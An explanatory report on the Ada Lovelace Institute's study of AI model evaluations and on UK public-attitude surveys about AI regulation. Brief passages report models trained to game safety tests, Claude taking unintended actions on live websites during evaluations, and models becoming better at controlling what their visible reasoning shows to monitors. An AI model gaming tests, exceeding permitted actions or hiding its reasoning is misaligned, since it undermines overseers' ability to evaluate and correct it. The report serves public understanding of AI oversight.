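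The Ada Lovelace Institute divided the wider problems into theoretical, practical and social ones. The theoretical problem is that nobody understands foundation models well enough to explain why a test predicts how a model will behave in use, as engineers can for aircraft parts. One practical problem is that good evaluations take so long that a new model may replace the old one before they finish. Another is that customers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, which can remove its safety features and make earlier results useless.

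The social problems concern power. Evaluators rarely involve the people a model might harm, and outsiders often need a good relationship with a company to get access. Companies can choose which tests to run and can ignore the results. One interviewee said some firms avoided evaluations so that nobody could later hold them responsible for known flaws. The notes show that this person worked for an AI developer, which makes the remark more telling, though it is still one person's account.

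The study's most important conclusion, which it attributes to 13 of the 16 interviewees, is that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. A model that passes a test may still have faults that the test did not find. AISI took the same view of its own work and said that it did not aim "to designate any system as 'safe'".

Interviewees agreed much less on whether anyone could set a meaningful pass mark. The study cites six who were pessimistic, especially about tests that ignore how people will use the model, and three who thought it possible with enough research. It counts one independent evaluator in both groups.

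The institute then ranked three ways in which governments might use evaluations, starting with the one it thought most workable at the time:

1. Exploration. Officials test new models to learn what they can do and which risks deserve attention.
2. Investigation. A regulator that already suspects a problem designs a test for it, and a bad result justifies a closer look at the company.
3. Licensing. A developer has to pass certain tests before it may release or sell a model.

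Licensing came last because it depends most on the tests being accurate. If an exploratory test is misleading, officials can weigh it against other evidence. With a licence, the same error could keep a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it. Companies would also have a strong reason to train models specifically to pass the test. The study compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Regulators could keep the test questions secret, but that would make it harder for the public to judge the regulators' work.

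This complicates the approval gate that the institute had recommended in *Safe before sale* seven months earlier. *Under the radar?* cites that proposal and adds that evaluations could be part of the evidence, along with audits and trials in realistic conditions. That helps, but a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. It would approve nothing if it demanded proof of safety, but might approve models on weak evidence if it accepted whatever tests existed. The institute's ranking suggests that an approval system should begin with a few well-understood dangers and add others as the tests improve.

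Sixteen people are too few to represent the field, and the count of 13 is only the number in this group who raised or accepted a point. None of the 16 came from an organisation of people affected by AI, although the study criticises evaluators for leaving such people out. The technical findings are stronger because independent published research on contaminated benchmarks and fine-tuning supports them.

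Public money funded the study through the Bridging Responsible AI Divides programme and a government research programme that set the initial hypotheses and requested outputs. DSIT officials commented on drafts. The study's message to ministers was nevertheless that voluntary agreements were no substitute for law.

### The tests since 2024

Later events have confirmed the study's doubts about benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a time one of the most widely quoted tests of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, as the interviewees feared, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark measured coding skill, but a safety benchmark with public questions could go wrong in the same ways.

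The complaint that tests bear no relation to real use now applies less to tests of skills. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures whether the results are as good as a professional's. But realistic tests carry risks. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, partly during evaluations. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which makes them safer but less like real use.

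AISI, now the AI Security Institute, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able, when asked, to control what their reasoning shows. In 2024 the interviewees worried mainly that companies might game the tests. Evaluators now also have to consider what a model might hide, which strengthens the study's call for methods that examine how a model works internally as well as what it produces.

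### AISI and the promised AI bill

AISI had no legal right to see a model before its release. In spring 2024, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, the press reported that AISI was struggling to get early access to several companies' latest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". By the end of the year, however, AISI and its American counterpart had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. Both companies took part voluntarily.

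The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not list a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. This was close to what the institute had wanted since 2023, at least for the largest developers. Without an AI bill, AISI was still relying on companies' cooperation in October 2026.

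In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had built much of the upstream expertise that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought would serve both camps, but then directed it mostly at the risks that concerned one of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute was largely right that the same capabilities could address both sets of risks, but too optimistic in expecting this to settle the dispute.

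The institute's other recommendations on foundation models had mixed results. AISI's testing went well beyond the pilot evaluations the institute had suggested in 2023. But the public record of AI harms it recommended has no obvious official equivalent, and developers still have no general duty to tell the UK government about large training runs. The Information Commissioner's Office consulted in 2024 on how data protection law applies to generative AI, and the government began a consultation on copyright that December. Ministers have put public money into AI, much of it for computing power. The government's Incubator for AI, which builds tools for civil servants and councils, is closer to what the institute recommended.

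Approval before release has more political support than it had in 2023. The Joint Committee has proposed it for high-risk systems in the UK, and Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models in the United States, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither country has made it law.

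## The surveys of public attitudes

The Ada Lovelace Institute has often told ministers that the public wants AI regulated. It bases this claim mostly on two national surveys that it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, both called "How do people feel about AI?". The first, which it cited in its critique of the white paper, covered 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. The second covered 3,513 adults across the UK in October and November 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the first survey began, so AI chatbots became widely known between the two surveys.

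### How the surveys worked

Both surveys used random-probability panels, which are standing groups of people whom a research company has selected by chance and invited to answer surveys. Kantar ran the first panel and the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) ran the second. Most people answered online, but interviewers telephoned those who did not use the internet or preferred the phone, 252 people in the first survey and 222 in the second. In 2024 NatCen invited 5,650 panel members, and 62% took part. That rate excludes people who had declined to join the panel.

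The researchers then weighted the answers so that both samples matched official population statistics. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each of its answers counts double. In the second survey, the weights also corrected for people's different chances of being selected and for those who did not reply.

The first survey had only 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable results by ethnicity, and weighting could not fix that. For the second, the researchers oversampled people whom surveys often miss. The sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The researchers had wanted at least 380 from each ethnic group, but the panel had only 353 Black members, all of whom had been invited. For the national results, the researchers weighted each oversampled group down to its share of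 the population.

The surveys asked about particular uses of AI because the term means different things to different people. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the first report, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, cited a 2022 government survey in which only 13% of people said they could fully explain the term. The researchers therefore described each use in a few sentences, then asked separately how beneficial and how concerning people found it.

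The first survey covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons. Each person answered questions on only nine of them, to keep the survey to about 20 minutes. The second survey asked everyone about all eight of the uses it covered. Six were repeated from the first survey, and the other two were mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT.

This approach has a drawback when few people know of a use of AI. In 2024, 93% of respondents had heard of driverless cars but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, so most people who gave an opinion on the welfare system had just learned about it from the survey.

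### Benefits and concerns

People could call the same use both beneficial and concerning, and many did. The second report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), gives these figures for five of the eight uses:

| Use | Beneficial | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 47% | 59% |
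| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

AI that estimates cancer risk from a scan was also popular, with 86% thinking it beneficial, although 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too much. According to the survey, an LLM might power a mental health chatbot, but LLMs were far more popular than these chatbots, a difference that a single question about "AI" would not have shown.

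The researchers compared the two surveys by subtracting each person's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score between −3 and +3. The average score for cancer scans fell from 1.58 to 1.34, and for police facial recognition from 1.23 to 1.17. Views of the benefits barely changed for most uses, but concern rose. The share of people concerned rose most for welfare assessments, from 44% to 59%.

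The institute reported that concern had risen about all six uses of AI repeated from the earlier survey. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports a rise for only five, leaving out driverless cars. Concern about driverless cars rose from 72% to 75%, but only about half of the first sample answered that question, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

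The second report also somewhat exaggerates how far opinion turned against welfare assessments. Its summary lists them among the uses whose benefits outweighed people's concerns in 2022, but the first report described the benefits and concerns as evenly balanced.

### Differences between groups

Concern about police facial recognition was much higher among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%) than in the population as a whole (39%). With only 198 Black respondents, the 57% could be off by seven to ten points either way, but that is less than the 18-point gap with the whole population. Facial recognition has tended to make more errors with darker-skinned faces, so these groups have a particular reason to worry about it.

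Neither group was more negative about AI in general. About 80% of each thought LLMs beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. People with low digital skills saw less benefit in LLMs than average, but were less concerned about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), oversimplified these results by describing "underrepresented populations" as more concerned and less likely to see benefits.

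Income had a more consistent effect. People on low incomes gave most uses lower scores than better-off people did, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. In a set of slides, *How do people feel about AI?*, the surveys' lead researcher, Modhvadia, called this group significantly more concerned about every technology surveyed. But the second report shows them less concerned than average about LLMs, at 42% against 47%.

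### Experience of harm

In the second survey, 67% of people said they had encountered at least one of four online harms at least a few times, and 39% said many times. False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud and deepfakes (58% each), then content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had come across deepfakes.

The institute called these "AI-related" harms in its press release, but the survey asked about harms that AI might have produced. For each harm, at least a fifth of people were unsure whether AI was involved. Seeing a deepfake also counted as experiencing harm, even if it didn't hurt or fool the person. So the 67% is better read as the share of people who have come across suspicious or nasty material online at least a few times than as the share whom AI has harmed.

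### The ten-point rise

The best-known result comes from a question about what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulations from a list rose from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024.

Any sample differs a little from the population by chance, so two surveys can give different results even if opinion has not changed. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For the gap between two percentages from simple random samples, it is:

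√(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) ≈ 0.0108, or about 1.1 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points. The rise was therefore probably between about 8 and 12 points.

These were not simple random samples, though, and weighting makes the results less precise because some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect measures this loss. If it were 2 for both surveys, the variance would double, as if each survey had questioned half as many people. The standard error would then be 1.5 points, and the range would widen to between 7 and 13 points. The design effect would have to exceed 22 before the range included zero, which is implausible for surveys like these, so chance alone does not explain the rise.

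Changes in the survey might explain some of the increase. The second survey added Northern Ireland, but only 156 of the 3,513 respondents lived there. Even if all of them had chosen laws and regulations, and the share in Great Britain had stayed at 62%, the total would have reached only about 64%.

The change of panel matters more. Kantar and NatCen recruited different people in different ways, and NatCen's respondents seem to have selected more options in general. The share who wanted a way to appeal against AI decisions rose from 59% to 65%, and the share who wanted those decisions explained rose from 54% to 61%. Respondents also selected more of the benefits. For example, 52% expected AI to speed up welfare decisions, up from 43%, and 64% expected it to reduce human error in predicting cancer, up from 53%. Not every answer rose in this way, and laws and regulations gained more than the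 other two safeguards. But part of that ten-point gain may come from NatCen's respondents selecting more options in general.

The wording changed too, at least in the introduction. In 2022 the researchers defined AI as technology for tasks that people commonly think require intelligence. In 2024 they referred to "human reasoning and logic" and added that AI can generate text, images, music and videos. Respondents in 2024 also considered LLMs and mental health chatbots, which were not in the first survey. The first report prints the answer itself in full, while the second refers to it only as "laws and regulations". The full questionnaire for the second survey is in a separate technical report.

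The institute warned in the second report that comparisons between the surveys were "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time". Its press release reported the rise in demand for regulation without that warning. Demand probably grew, but the surveys cannot show exactly how much.

### Comfort and support for a law

NatCen says on its page that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", but the question asked whether laws would make people more comfortable with AI. A person might feel more comfortable if a law existed but think it not worth the cost to business. Someone else might already be comfortable with AI and still want a law to protect other people. Actual support for legislation could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

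The answer also covered very different laws. In 2022 it combined banning certain uses with guiding the use of all AI, so people could tick it whether they wanted a few strict bans or mild rules for everything. Their answers don't show whether they would prefer a new regulator, a duty on existing regulators to have regard to the AI principles, or compulsory tests for foundation models.

The second survey also included a question closer to policy, about how important it was for government or regulators, rather than companies alone, to have particular powers. About 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is good evidence that few people want companies to have the final say. But the risk was a premise of the question, and the harder political decision is how much evidence of harm a regulator should need before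 it acts.

The surveys also asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI. In 2022, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most popular answer. In 2024, 58% did, and the same share chose the companies developing AI. The two years' figures are hard to compare because people could choose up to two answers in 2022, while the second report mentions no such limit.

### Left and right

Ministers might discount demand for regulation if it came mainly from their opponents. *BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in NatCen's British Social Attitudes series, used answers from the second survey to compare the views of the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents, and of the most libertarian and most authoritarian thirds. The scores again run from −3 to +3.

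| Use | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Political views made the most difference to attitudes towards the state using AI to police people or decide their benefits. The left-wing and right-wing groups differed mostly in how concerned they were. For example, they were about equally likely to see mental health chatbots as beneficial, but 68% of the left-wing group were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right-wing group. Most of these differences remained after the researchers allowed for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills, though the links between political views and attitudes were fairly weak.

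About seven in ten people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, with little difference across the political spectrum. Sippy and colleagues contrast this with research in the United States, where conservatives tend to think AI is risky but oppose regulating it. The chapter does not independently confirm the 72% figure, because it uses the same people's answers to the same question.

### The December 2025 polling

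In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed another 1,928 UK adults, this time only about regulation. It published the results in December, just after the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" on AI.

Accounts differ on what the headline figure of 89% measured. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes it as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, wrote that 89% thought it important for AI to be regulated independently, and listed the powers as separate results. Parker reported that 89% also wanted government or regulators to be able to halt harmful tools, 85% wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82% wanted compulsory safety testing.

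The two descriptions are close but not equivalent. Parker's version does not show that 89% want a new AI regulator, because someone who thinks independent regulation is important may be happy for the Information Commissioner's Office or the Financial Conduct Authority to do it, as the white paper intended.

This poll improved on the earlier surveys by mentioning trade-offs. In it, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Almost three quarters agreed that ethical or social objections can justify limiting or prohibiting some uses, even at an economic cost. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so the low figure for lighter rules is especially informative.

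The answer about proof of safety is awkward for the institute, which had concluded in *Under the radar?* that evaluations cannot prove a model safe. The public may want a standard that no existing test can meet. Ministers could reasonably take the answer as a demand for caution, but they could not write it into law as it stands.

### Other surveys and the argument about trust

Other polls also suggest that the exact percentages depend on the question. According to the first Ada-Turing report, a 2019 government survey found that 33% favoured an independent AI regulator and another 22% favoured a government one. The difference between 33% and the institute's 89% does not measure how opinion changed, because the 2019 survey asked who should regulate AI and the institute's survey asked how important independence was. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research,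 similarly warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Questions about public data show the same effect. In DSIT's 2025/26 public engagement survey, 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns. In the second Ada-Turing survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI. The same person could easily give both answers, since many people trust the NHS with their records but would not want it to share them with a technology company.

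The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, reported similar unease in September 2025 but drew a different conclusion. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults for the institute that summer, also from a random-probability panel. About 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* also found that opinion depended on the use: 40% were comfortable with AI that personalises staff training, but 56% were uncomfortable with AI that monitors employees' performance for their appraisals.

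The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to AI adoption, and so to economic growth. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* that the Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to strengthen existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argues that distrust slows adoption, but concludes that Britain needs binding rules. The polls cannot settle this disagreement, because none tested whether a new law would raise trust more than better-funded regulators would.

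Helen Margetts worked on both Ada-Turing surveys and co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's paper, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*.

Later polling casts doubt on the premise they share. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that concern was rising. A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust, so distrust has evidently not kept people away from chatbots.

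Public attitudes may matter more for the uses of AI that divided people most in the Ada-Turing surveys. A person who distrusts ChatGPT can stop using it, but a benefit claimant cannot choose whether the Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to assess their claim. Claimants who object would have to complain, appeal or vote. High use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people accept AI in public services.
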